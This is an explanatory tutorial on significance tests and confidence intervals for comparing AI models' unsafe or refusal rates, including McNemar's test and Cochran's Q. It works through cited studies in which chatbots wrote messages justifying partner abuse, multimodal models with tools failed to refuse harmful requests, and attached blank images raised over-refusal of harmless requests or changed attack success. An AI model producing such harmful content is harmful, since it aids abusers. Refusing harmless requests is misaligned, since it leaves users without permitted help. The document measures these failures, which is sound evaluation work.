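The mid-p version of Fisher's test adds half the probability of the observed split to the full probability of more extreme ones. This removes the guarantee that the false positive rate is at most 5%, but the rate rarely exceeds 5% by much. Fay and Hunsberger cite calculations for 3,125 combinations of sample size and true rate, in which the false positive rate of mid-p tests at the 5% level typically stayed within 5% in 90 to 95% of cases.

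In common software packages, the two-sided Fisher test can be inconsistent with the confidence interval reported with it. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, with 7 events in 262 against 30 in 494, the p-value is 0.04996, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.177 to 1.014, which includes 1, the value for no difference.

### Barnard's and Boschloo's tests

In a safety evaluation, researchers decide how many prompts to send but not how many unsafe responses they will get. George Barnard proposed a test in 1945 that fits this design because it lets the total number of unsafe responses vary. The test adds up the probabilities of all possible pairs of unsafe counts for the two models that are at least as extreme as the observed pair. That sum depends on the unknown unsafe rate that the models share under the null hypothesis, so the test uses the rate that makes the sum largest.

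These tests can give quite different p-values in a small experiment. Suppose each model received 4 prompts, and A gave no unsafe responses while B gave 4. Fisher's test treats the total of 4 unsafe responses as fixed. There are 70 ways to place them among 8 prompts, and 2 of those are this uneven, so p = 2/70, or 0.029. Barnard's test uses the largest probability of a 0–4 or 4–0 result across all possible shared rates of unsafe responses. That maximum occurs at a rate of 50%, so p = 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.008, which is less than a third of Fisher's p-value.

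When the total can vary, tests of this family differ in how they rank the possible results, and so in which results count as "at least as extreme". Boschloo's test ranks them by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value never exceeds Fisher's, so for A and B it is at most 0.042, and the test still limits the false positive rate to 5%. It is therefore at least as powerful as Fisher's test whatever the true rates are.

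Yates defended Fisher's approach by arguing that the total carries almost no information about which model is safer, so an analyst should treat it as given. He also argued that the power advantage of the alternatives comes from attaching too much importance to a fixed cut-off. Researchers who report the p-value itself have less reason to care whether a test's significance level can be exactly 5%. Fay and Hunsberger note that most of the statisticians who discussed Yates's paper, including Barnard, agreed with him.

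Exact tests that don't fix the total number of events can also give strange results in very small samples. Fay and Hunsberger describe a comparison between a group with 5 events in 9 members and a group with 7 in 7, for which one such two-sided test gives p = 0.0496. Adding an eighth member to the second group would raise the p-value either way, to 0.0510 if that member had an event and to 0.172 if not. The analyst also can't halve 0.0496 to get a valid one-sided p-value, as one can with the z-test.

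The pooled z-test is adequate for samples of about 100 per model with a few dozen unsafe responses. When counts are small, Boschloo's test is better if a false positive would be a serious problem, and the mid-p version of Fisher's test is a quick substitute. As with intervals, researchers need to choose the test before they see the counts.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference that a test detects. The Wilson intervals for A (7.0% to 19.8%) and B (16.7% to 33.2%) overlap, but the test gives p = 0.027.

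For both true rates to lie where the intervals overlap, A's would have to be near the top of its interval and B's near the bottom of its own. With independent samples, two errors that large in opposite directions seldom occur together. The standard error of the gap accounts for this by combining the separate standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), whereas the overlap check in effect uses SE_A + SE_B. For A and B, these come to 5.4 and 7.5 points. Multiplying by 1.96 shows that the gap must exceed about 10.5 points to be significant at the 5% level, but about 14.7 points for the intervals not to overlap. The observed gap of 12 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

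When the two standard errors are equal, calling a difference significant only if the 95% intervals don't overlap amounts to testing at about the 0.006 level. If A's count stays at 12, the pooled z-test becomes significant once B reaches 23 unsafe responses, but the Wilson intervals don't separate until B reaches 28. When B has 27, the intervals still overlap even though the p-value is 0.007. Separate intervals from independent samples are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one.

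### Newcombe's interval for the gap

Robert Newcombe compared 11 methods for the difference between independent proportions in 1998 and proposed one that corrects exactly this mistake. It takes the Wilson limits for each model (l for lower, u for upper) and combines their distances from the observed rates by squaring and adding:

lower limit = d − √( (p̂B − lB)² + (uA − p̂A)² )

upper limit = d + √( (uB − p̂B)² + (p̂A − lA)² )

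The gap is smallest when B's rate is low and A's is high, so the lower limit uses B's lower distance (24 − 16.7 = 7.3 points) and A's upper distance (19.8 − 12 = 7.8 points). The lower limit is therefore 12 − √(7.3² + 7.8²), or 1.3 points. The upper limit uses the other two distances and is 12 + √(9.2² + 5.0²), or 22.5 points. Adding the distances directly would give a lower limit of 12 − 15.1 = −3.1 points, because the two Wilson intervals overlap by 3.1 points.

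Statisticians later generalised the idea as the "method of variance estimates recovery". The variance near a Wilson limit can be estimated from the distance between that limit and the observed rate, and *Confidence Intervals for the Risk Difference in Combined Unilateral and Bilateral Data* (2026) attributes the method's better performance in small and moderate samples to this. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020) points out that the ordinary Wald interval for the gap is a special case, obtained by putting Wald limits into the same formula.

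| Method | Interval for B − A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wald (unpooled) | 1.5 to 22.5 |
| Agresti-Caffo (add one unsafe and one safe response per model) | 1.2 to 22.3 |
| Newcombe | 1.3 to 22.5 |
| Elliptically optimal | −1.9 to 25.4 |

The first three methods nearly agree for A and B, but they diverge when unsafe responses are rare. If neither model gave an unsafe response in 100 prompts, the Wald interval for the gap would run from 0 to 0, while Newcombe's would run from −3.7 to 3.7 points. Mohammed (2026), in *The Elliptically Optimal Confidence Interval*, calculated the Wald interval's exact coverage and found it below the stated level almost everywhere.

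The last row of the table is Mohammed's proposal, which extends Wilson's reasoning to two rates at once. Its interval includes every gap that fits the data for at least one pair of true rates, so it effectively uses the largest variance that a given gap allows. For a 12-point gap and equal samples, that is the variance for rates of 44% and 56%. Mohammed acknowledges that the interval contains the true gap too often when both rates are near 0% or 100%, as they often are in safety results. For A and B, the interval includes zero, so it would miss a difference that the z-test finds. Newcombe's interval is a better default here.

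A formula can also contain the overlap mistake. Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint on how chatbots handle requests to justify abuse, give an interval for the ratio of two rates that they attribute to Newcombe. They divide the first rate's lower Wilson limit by the second's upper limit to get the bottom of the interval, and the first's upper limit by the second's lower limit to get the top. This interval excludes 1 only if the two Wilson intervals don't overlap. For B's rate over A's, which is 2.0, it runs from 0.84 to 4.75. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) describes a version of the squaring method for ratios, which gives 1.07 to 3.74. Lyu and colleagues' formula is conservative, so a difference that it detects is probably real, but it can miss others.

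### Six models and one chi-squared test

Lyu and colleagues tested six systems in December 2025 with prompts asking for a first-person message that justifies digital abuse, such as tracking a partner's location. They wrote 320 scenarios, varying the relationship, the type of abuse, the history of consent and the victim's resistance, and worded each in five ways. Every system received 1,600 prompts:

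| System | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 2512 | 0 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 3 | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 6 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1,458 | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,546 | 96.6% |

Their chi-squared test has 5 degrees of freedom and a statistic of 8,653.11, above the 11.07 needed for significance at the 0.05 level. They also report a value of 0.95 for Cramér's V, which rescales chi-squared to run from 0 (no association) to 1. Both figures follow from the counts in the table.

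However, the chi-squared test assumes that all 9,600 responses are independent, even though the six systems received the same 1,600 prompts. Cochran's Q is the matching omnibus test for this paired design. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a comparison less sensitive. The chi-squared test also treats five wordings of one scenario as independent prompts, which overstates the evidence.

Neither problem changes the main finding. Even if all five wordings of a scenario always produced the same result, each system would still have 320 independent observations and the statistic would be about 1,731. Lyu and colleagues also describe their chi-squared tests as descriptive rather than confirmatory. They used McNemar's test in a separate experiment, for which they built 300 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in their description of the victim.

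The small differences in the table are less certain. A pooled z-test of Gemini's 14 refusals against Mistral's 0 gives p = 0.0002 if the prompts are independent. But the 14 refusals could come from as few as three scenarios, and Fisher's test on 3 of 320 scenarios against 0 gives p = 0.25.

ChatGPT failed to refuse 142 prompts and Claude 54, which gives an ordinary chi-squared statistic of 42.1. McNemar's statistic, the correct one for paired results, depends on how many prompts both systems failed on. Lyu and colleagues don't report that number, but their breakdowns by relationship and resistance show that it can't exceed 47. McNemar's statistic would be about 40 if the two systems had no failures in common and about 76 if they shared 47.

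## When do two models need McNemar's test?

McNemar's test applies when two models, or one model under two conditions, answer the same prompts and each response is classed as safe or unsafe. The total numbers of safe and unsafe responses don't determine the result on their own, as the comparison of ChatGPT and Claude showed.

### The paired table

Suppose that A and B now receive the same 100 prompts and again give 12 and 24 unsafe responses. Many different tables fit those totals. In this one, most of A's failures fall on prompts where B also failed:

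| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 10 | 2 (b) | 12 |
| A safe | 14 (c) | 74 | 88 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

In this one, the models mostly fail on different prompts:

| | B unsafe | B safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 2 | 10 (b) | 12 |
| A safe | 22 (c) | 66 | 88 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

If the two models' failures were independent, both would fail on about 3 prompts (12% of 24). The 10–22 table is close to that, while in the 2–14 table the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

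### From a fair coin to a test statistic

Each model's unsafe rate is the share of prompts where both models fail plus the share where only that model fails. The first share is the same for both, so the two rates are equal only if A failing alone is as likely as B failing alone. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair (a prompt where only one model fails) is therefore like a toss of a fair coin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same coin-toss comparison to explain its tests of different software pipelines on 635 rules.

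With m = b + c discordant pairs, a fair coin gives b an average of m/2 and a standard deviation of ½√m. The distance of b from its average, in standard deviations, is

z = (b − m/2) ÷ (½√m) = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

and squaring it gives the statistic that Quinn McNemar published in 1947:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. For the 2–14 table it is 144 ÷ 16 = 9.0 (p = 0.003), and for the 10–22 table it is 144 ÷ 32 = 4.5 (p = 0.034). B has 12 more failures than A in both tables, but an excess of 12 is more surprising among 16 disagreements than among 32. The unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.027 for both tables because it uses only the totals.

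### What the other prompts contribute

McNemar's formula leaves out the 84 prompts on which the models agree in the 2–14 table. A prompt that both models fail adds one to each model's failure count, and a prompt that neither fails adds nothing, so neither kind favours A or B. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states that such pairs carry no information about a difference. That is true for the test, but the size of the difference is (c − b) ÷ n, where n includes the prompts on which the models agree.

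*FutureBench* (2026), which measures how often language models adopt a false answer, shows that a low p-value can accompany a small change. When its researchers changed the prompt for DeepSeek-V3, the model newly adopted the false answer on 22 questions and dropped it on 5. The p-value is 0.002, but the adoption rate rose by only 1.9 percentage points because the test set had 902 questions. The same 22 and 5 among 100 questions would give the same p-value and a rise of 17 points.

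### Asymptotic, exact and mid-p versions

The chi-squared calculation is called the asymptotic version of the test because its approximation improves as the number of discordant pairs grows. The exact version uses the coin-tossing probabilities directly. For the 10–22 table, the chance of 10 or fewer heads in 32 tosses is 2.505%. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives p = 0.0501.

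The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. A fair coin gives exactly 10 heads in 32 tosses 1.502% of the time, so the mid-p value is 0.0501 − 0.0150, or 0.035. In general, when b and c differ,

exact p = 2 × P(X ≤ the smaller of b and c)

mid-p = exact p − P(X = b)

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses. When b and c are equal, the exact p-value is 1.

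In 1948, Allen Edwards proposed a fourth version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. Like Yates's correction for independent samples, it approximates the exact test.

| Version | 2–14 | 10–22 | 0–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 0.003 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Asymptotic with continuity correction | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.074 |
| Exact | 0.004 | 0.0501 | 0.063 |
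| Mid-p | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The last column shows that the exact test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level with fewer than 6 discordant pairs, even if all of them go the same way.

The exact test is conservative for the same reason as Fisher's. With 32 discordant pairs, the possible p-values jump from 0.020 for a 9–23 split to 0.0501 for 10–22. At the 5% level, the test therefore rejects the null hypothesis only when the split is at least as uneven as 9–23, so its false positive rate is 2.0% instead of 5%.

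For some numbers of discordant pairs, the mid-p test makes the opposite error and rejects the null hypothesis too often. With 16 discordant pairs, it rejects at a 4–12 split, which gives a false positive rate of 7.7%. The rate is 3.5% with 15 pairs and 3.1% with 18. Even with a fixed number of prompts, the number of discordant pairs varies between samples, so the high and low rates tend to average out.

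### A comparison of the versions

The traditional advice is to use the asymptotic test for large samples and the exact test for small ones. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked this advice by calculating false positive rates for 9,595 scenarios. The scenarios combined 19 sample sizes from 10 to 100 pairs, 101 true rates from 0% to 100%, and five strengths of association between the paired outcomes. In every scenario the two true rates were equal, so any significant result was a false positive. The researchers enumerated all possible outcomes to avoid simulation error.

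They also included an exact unconditional test by Samy Suissa and Jonathan Shuster. It covers every table that the full set of pairs could have produced, so it also uses the concordant pairs. Like Barnard's test for independent samples, it takes the largest p-value over the possible values of an unknown quantity, here the probability that a pair is discordant.

| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Scenarios above 5% |
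|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 4.30% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Asymptotic with continuity correction | 1.90% | 3.57% | none |
| Exact | 2.01% | 3.67% | none |
| Mid-p | 3.49% | 4.95% | none |
| Exact unconditional | 3.73% | 4.95% | none |

Contrary to what the traditional advice implies, the asymptotic test's false-positive rate exceeded 5% more often in larger samples. It did so in 52% of the scenarios with 65 to 100 pairs but only 3.7% of those with 10 to 30, and never by much. The exact test's rate stayed well below 5% even in the larger samples, which reduced its power. Averaged over several settings, the asymptotic test needed 42 pairs to detect a 25-point difference 80% of the time, while the mid-p test needed 43 and the exact test 49.

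Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p or exact unconditional test in any situation, and the asymptotic test for researchers who can accept a false-positive rate slightly above 5%. They advise against ever using the exact conditional test or the continuity correction, but many researchers still use them. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* applies the continuity correction. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, uses the exact conditional test because some of its discordant counts were small.

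The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%. The mid-p test has no such guarantee, although its rate stayed below 5% in the scenarios that Fagerland and colleagues tried. For a developer checking whether an update made a model less safe, missing a real deterioration is usually worse than a false alarm. The exact test is more likely to miss one, so the mid-p test is the better default for that purpose.

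The study's averages cover true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and Fagerland and colleagues caution that this gives extreme rates more weight than they have in typical research. Safety results often lie at those extremes, where discordant pairs are scarce and every version of the test is more conservative. The averages also cover only samples of up to 100 pairs. One of the study's medical examples suggests that the choice of version matters less as discordant pairs accumulate. Of 21 children tested before and after a transplant, 8 changed status, 7 in one direction and 1 in the other. McNemar's statistic is 4.5, the same as for the 10–22 table, but the exact p-value is 0.070 instead of 0.0501.

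### What pairing gains

Take B's score (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) minus A's on each prompt. The average of these differences is the gap between the two unsafe rates. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so for n independent prompts

variance of the gap = [ pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) − 2 Cov ] ÷ n

The covariance measures how much the models' failures coincide. For safe-or-unsafe outcomes, it is the share of prompts where both models fail minus the share expected if they failed independently, pA × pB. If each model gets separate prompts, the covariance is zero and the unpaired formula applies. Pairing therefore lowers the variance by twice the covariance divided by n.

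For A and B, the first two terms add up to 0.288. The overlap expected by chance is 0.12 × 0.24, or 0.029, so the covariance in the 2–14 table is 0.10 − 0.029 = 0.071 and the bracket falls to 0.146. This reduces the standard error of the gap from 5.4 points to 3.8. Researchers using separate prompts for each model would need about 198 per model instead of 100 to match that precision.

When the two models' scores have equal variances, the proportional reduction in variance equals the correlation between the scores, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. In a worked example with this correlation, Miller puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.

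Miller also shows that the covariance comes only from shared difficulty, because the random parts of the two models' answers are independent. The gain disappears if the prompts that are hard for A are no harder than average for B. It also disappears if A has the same 12% chance of responding unsafely to every prompt, because no prompt is then harder for A than any other. If A never fails, its score doesn't vary, so the covariance is zero however often B fails.

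The covariance can also be negative. In the 10–22 table, the models share 2 failures, fewer than the 2.9 expected by chance, so accounting for the pairing raises the standard error slightly, from 5.4 points to 5.5. McNemar's test gives a larger p-value than the unpaired test (0.034 against 0.027), but it is the right test because the unpaired test assumes independent samples and these models were tested on the same items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes an unpaired test of shared items as invalid and less powerful, though it is less powerful only when the covariance is positive, as it usually is.

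Overlapping intervals are an even worse guide to whether two models differ when their results are paired. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, the separate intervals extend 15 to 25 points on either side of each score, and the paper recommends relying on the paired comparisons instead.

### When a paper gives only totals

Many papers report an unsafe rate for each model and nothing about which prompts failed. The totals still limit what McNemar's test could have shown. Write D for the difference between the totals, here 12. Since c = b + D, the statistic is

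χ² = D² ÷ (D + 2b)

For A and B, b can be anything from 0 (B failed wherever A did) to 12 (the models never failed together):

| Both unsafe | b–c | χ² | Asymptotic p | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0–12 | 12.0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 2–14 | 9.0 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 6–18 | 6.0 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 10–22 | 4.5 | 0.034 | 0.0501 | 0.035 |
| 0 | 12–24 | 4.0 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.047 |

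The asymptotic and mid-p tests would be significant at the 0.05 level no matter how many failures the two models shared, but the exact test would be significant only if they shared at least 3.

McNemar's statistic can't exceed D, the difference between the two models' totals, so the asymptotic test can't reach the cut-off of 3.84 if the totals differ by 3 or less. The smallest possible statistic is D² divided by the sum of the totals, provided that the sum is no larger than the number of prompts. If that minimum is above 3.84, the difference is significant whatever the overlap. For totals of 12 and 23, the statistic lies between 3.46 and 11, so the discordant counts are needed to tell whether the difference is significant. A table of results by topic can narrow the range, because the overlap within each topic can't exceed the smaller of the two models' counts for that topic.

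### Intervals for a paired difference

The paired Wald interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error just derived, or 4.5 to 19.5 points for the 2–14 table. Its width shrinks to zero when there are no discordant pairs, which is a usual fault of Wald intervals.

Robert Newcombe's method 10, also from 1998, adapts his squaring method for independent samples. It starts from the same Wilson limits and subtracts a term for the correlation φ between the models' outcomes:

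lower limit = d − √( (p̂B − lB)² − 2φ(p̂B − lB)(uA − p̂A) + (uA − p̂A)² )

upper limit = d + √( (uB − p̂B)² − 2φ(uB − p̂B)(p̂A − lA) + (p̂A − lA)² )

Here d is the difference between the two rates. The numerator of φ is the product of the two concordant counts minus the product of the two discordant counts, which for the 2–14 table is 10 × 74 − 2 × 14 = 712. If this is positive, method 10 subtracts n/2 from it, going no lower than zero, which makes the interval slightly wider. That leaves 712 − 50 = 662. Dividing by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals, √(12 × 88 × 24 × 76) = 1,388, gives φ = 0.48.

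The Wilson distances are the same as before, so the lower limit is 12 − √(7.3² − 2 × 0.48 × 7.3 × 7.8 + 7.8²), or 4.3 points. The upper limit is 12 + √(9.2² − 2 × 0.48 × 9.2 × 5.0 + 5.0²), or 20.1 points.

Toshiro Tango's score interval, published in the same year, applies Wilson's reasoning to the gap itself. It keeps every candidate gap δ that satisfies

|c − b − nδ| ≤ 1.96 × √( n[ 2q + δ(1 − δ) ] )

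where q is the best estimate of the probability that only A fails, assuming that the true gap is δ. It is the positive root of

2nq² + [ (2n − c + b)δ − (b + c) ]q − bδ(1 − δ) = 0

For the 2–14 table, the Tango interval runs from 4.8 to 20.5 points. It excludes a true gap of 4 points, which would put the observed 12 points 2.1 standard errors away, but includes a gap of 6 points, which would put it 1.6 standard errors away. At δ = 0 the condition reduces to McNemar's asymptotic test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant.

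| Method | 2–14 | 10–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Wald | 4.5 to 19.5 | 1.2 to 22.8 |
| Newcombe's method 10 | 4.3 to 20.1 | 1.0 to 22.8 |
| Tango | 4.8 to 20.5 | 1.0 to 23.0 |
| Newcombe for independent samples | 1.3 to 22.5 | 1.3 to 22.5 |

All three paired intervals for the 10–22 table exclude zero, although the exact p-value is just above 0.05. Tango's interval is the natural one to report with the asymptotic test. Newcombe's interval is nearly the same and doesn't require solving an equation.

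A confidence interval is most useful when McNemar's test has no discordant pairs to compare. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid items under either of two prompts. The p-value is 1, but the reported interval for the difference runs from −16 to +16 points, which matches Newcombe's method. With only 20 items, the result can't rule out a difference of up to 16 points in either direction.

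### Refusal with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma et al., 2026) used McNemar's test to check whether giving a model tools weakens its refusals. Eleven multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, answered harmful requests from three benchmarks. Each model answered every request once without tools and once with four tools, which let it tag an image, zoom in, read its text or run code on it. A language-model judge then decided whether the model had failed to refuse.

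The failure rate rose for every model on every benchmark, by 5.7 percentage points on average. In all 33 comparisons, more requests failed only with tools than failed only without them, and every p-value was below 0.05. The counts for five of the comparisons show how much the evidence varied:

| Model and benchmark | Requests | Failed only with tools | Failed only without | p | Gap from these counts | Gap from published rates |
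|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V-Turbo, HoliSafe | 4,016 | 852 | 296 | < 0.0001 | 13.8 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, VLSBench | 2,241 | 171 | 60 | < 0.0001 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6, VLSBench | 2,241 | 243 | 89 | < 0.0001 | 6.9 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4, MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 113 | 71 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5, VLSBench | 2,241 | 236 | 192 | 0.038 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The last row shows the gain from pairing. An unpaired z-test on Kimi-K2.5's two published failure rates, 49.3% and 51.6%, would give a p-value of about 0.12.

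A model that varies its answers would produce discordant pairs even if researchers ran the same condition twice, so we can't conclude that tools made Kimi-K2.5 safer on 192 requests. Such random flips should go both ways equally often, so the evidence that tools had an effect is the excess of 44 in one direction.

The last two columns should agree, because the gap between two paired rates equals the difference between the discordant counts divided by the number of requests. For Kimi-K2.6 on VLSBench they differ by 10 points, possibly because the test left out requests with a missing result in one condition. The effect has the same direction in all 33 comparisons, but its size is less certain where the two columns differ.

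Pairing controls only for differences in the requests, and the two conditions also had different instructions. Takehi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the five proprietary models with shorter instructions. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 percentage points with the short instructions and 4.2 with the detailed ones, so the wording explains little of the effect.

### Refusal with a blank image attached

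Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, changed even less between conditions. They sent each request as text, then sent the identical text with a blank white image attached. They used the same image file every time, so it contained no information about the request. On 100 harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 12% to 63% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change.

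Zhang and colleagues print b and c beside many of their results and point out that the exact p-value depends on nothing else, so readers can recompute it. If all the discordant pairs go one way, the exact p-value is simply 2 × 0.5^(b + c). For 18 pairs, that is 0.000008. The counts also allow readers to apply a version of the test that the researchers did not use, as in the last column here:

| Outcome and model | Without → with image | Only with image | Only without | Exact p | Mid-p |
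|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless requests, Qwen3-VL-8B | 51% → 83% | 32 | 0 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Refusal of harmless requests, Gemma 3 12B | 4% → 13% | 10 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Attack success, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 0 | 18 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% → 5% | 0 | 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Attack success, GPT-4o mini | 6% → 1% | 0 | 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
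| Attack success with requests disguised as code, Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% → 73% | 16 | 6 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

In the last two rows, the version of McNemar's test determines whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level, before any correction for the number of tests. The last row matters most for safety because the image made attacks more successful there. Its counts of 16 and 6 happen to match those in an example from Fagerland and colleagues' paper, which uses a study of 161 myeloma patients. Newcombe's method 10 gives an interval of 0.8 to 19.0 points for the rise in attack success, which excludes zero even though the exact test isn't significant.

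Recomputing the intervals in Zhang and colleagues' paper may give slightly different results. The paper names method 10, but at least some of its intervals match the formula without the subtraction of n/2. For Pixtral 12B, the image raised attack success from 48% to 81%, with discordant counts of 37 and 4. The printed interval for the rise is 21.8 to 43.0 points, while the full method 10 gives 21.6 to 43.2.

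The researchers ran both conditions of each comparison at the same time, because the models' answers varied between runs even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate without an image was 51%, 54% and 53% in three runs. If one condition had come from an earlier run, the discordant pairs would also have reflected any drift between the two dates.

Their first sample was unrepresentative, and pairing did not correct this. They took their 100 harmless requests from the start of a file sorted by topic, so all concerned deception or harassment. They repeated the test on three of the models with 300 requests spread over ten topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 158 requests only with the image and 1 only without it. The image therefore raised its refusal rate by 52.3 percentage points, compared with 51 in the first sample.

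## How are three or more models or conditions compared?

Cochran's Q is a single omnibus test of whether any of three or more models differ. Running McNemar's test on each pair of models instead adds another chance of a false positive with every extra test. William Cochran published Q in 1950, in *The Comparison of Percentages in Matched Samples*. Meta-analysis has a different statistic with the same name, which measures how much the results of separate studies disagree. *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic* is about the meta-analysis statistic, and software for that statistic won't run the test described here.

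### Cochran's Q from row and column totals

Suppose that models A, B and C receive the same 100 prompts, with these new counts:

| Models with an unsafe response | Prompts | Unsafe models per prompt (R) | R × (3 − R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| C only | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C | 7 | 2 | 2 |
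| All three | 8 | 3 | 0 |

A gives 15 unsafe responses (2 + 2 + 3 + 8), B gives 23 and C gives 30. In a table with one row per prompt and one column per model, these are the column totals, and R is the row total. For k models,

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Cⱼ − N/k)² ÷ Σ Rᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

where Cⱼ is the total for model j, Rᵢ is the total for prompt i, and N is the number of unsafe responses from all models together, here 68.

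The numerator measures how far the models' totals are from their average of 22.67. The deviations are −7.67, 0.33 and 7.33. Their squares add up to 112.67, and multiplying by 3 × 2 gives 676. In the denominator, each of the 32 prompts with a mixed outcome contributes 2, for a total of 64. Q is therefore 676 ÷ 64, or 10.56. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2 here, so the p-value is 0.005.

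The denominator is the variance each model's total would have if the models were interchangeable. On a prompt where R of the k models are unsafe, each model would then have probability R/k of being one of them, so its outcome would have variance R(k − R) ÷ k². Adding this up over all prompts gives 64 ÷ 9, or about 7.1, so each model's total would have a standard deviation of about 2.7 around the average of 22.67. A's total is 2.9 standard deviations below that average, and C's is 2.75 above it. The remaining factor, (k − 1)/k, accounts for the totals having to add up to N, and it makes Q average k − 1 when the models are interchangeable.

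As in McNemar's test, prompts on which all the models agree (here the 60 with no failures and the 8 that all three models failed) don't affect the result. *Note on the Cochran Q Test* (Tate and Brown, 1970) found that secondary sources often presented the test incorrectly because their writers had missed this point.

Q can also be written in terms of pairs of models. R(k − R) is the number of ways to pick one unsafe and one safe model on a prompt, so the denominator is the total number of discordant pairs over all pairs of models. The squared gaps between the models' totals add up to k times the sum of squared deviations. Therefore

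Q = (k − 1) × (sum of squared gaps) ÷ (sum of discordant pairs)

In the example, the gaps are 8, 15 and 7, and the models disagree on 18 prompts (A and B), 23 (A and C) and 23 (B and C). This gives 2 × (64 + 225 + 49) ÷ 64, which is again 10.56. With two models there is only one gap, b − c, and one discordant count, b + c, so Q reduces to (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), the asymptotic version of McNemar's statistic.

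An ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the pairing, gives a statistic of 6.43 and a p-value of 0.040. It divides the same 112.67 by 17.5, whereas Q in effect divides it by 10.7. Q's divisor is smaller because the models tend to fail on the same prompts. All three fail on 8 prompts, but we would expect about 1 if their failures were independent.

### What Q assumes when nothing differs

Researchers usually describe the null hypothesis of Cochran's Q as equal unsafe rates, but the calculation makes the stronger assumption that the models' outcomes are exchangeable within each prompt. For example, if exactly two of three models fail on a prompt, each pair of models must be equally likely to be the pair that fails.

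Equal unsafe rates guarantee exchangeability for two models, but not for three or more. Suppose that A and B are copies of one model and always give the same outcome, while C is a different model with the same unsafe rate. A and B have the same discordant counts against C, so Q is exactly twice McNemar's statistic for A and C. Q exceeds its 5% cut-off of 5.99 whenever McNemar's statistic exceeds 3.00, which happens about 8.3% of the time in large samples. With four copies and one different model, the false positive rate is about 12%.

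*Note on Cochran's Q-Test for the Comparison of Correlated Proportions* (1973) gives the general result that the true significance level of Q can be higher than the stated one unless the correlations between the conditions are also equal under the null hypothesis. Safety comparisons often don't meet this requirement, since a developer may test several checkpoints of one model alongside a competitor's model, or four mild rewordings of a prompt alongside a drastic one. A very small p-value will still indicate a significant difference, but one just below 0.05 may not. Pairwise McNemar tests avoid this problem because each involves only two conditions.

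The chi-squared approximation can also fail when few prompts have mixed outcomes. Suppose A, B and C agree on every prompt except three, and only C is unsafe on those three. Q is 6.0 and the chi-squared p-value is 0.0498. But if each of the three failures were equally likely to belong to any model, all three would belong to the same one with probability 3 ÷ 27, or 0.11. Both p-values stay the same however many prompts the models agree on.

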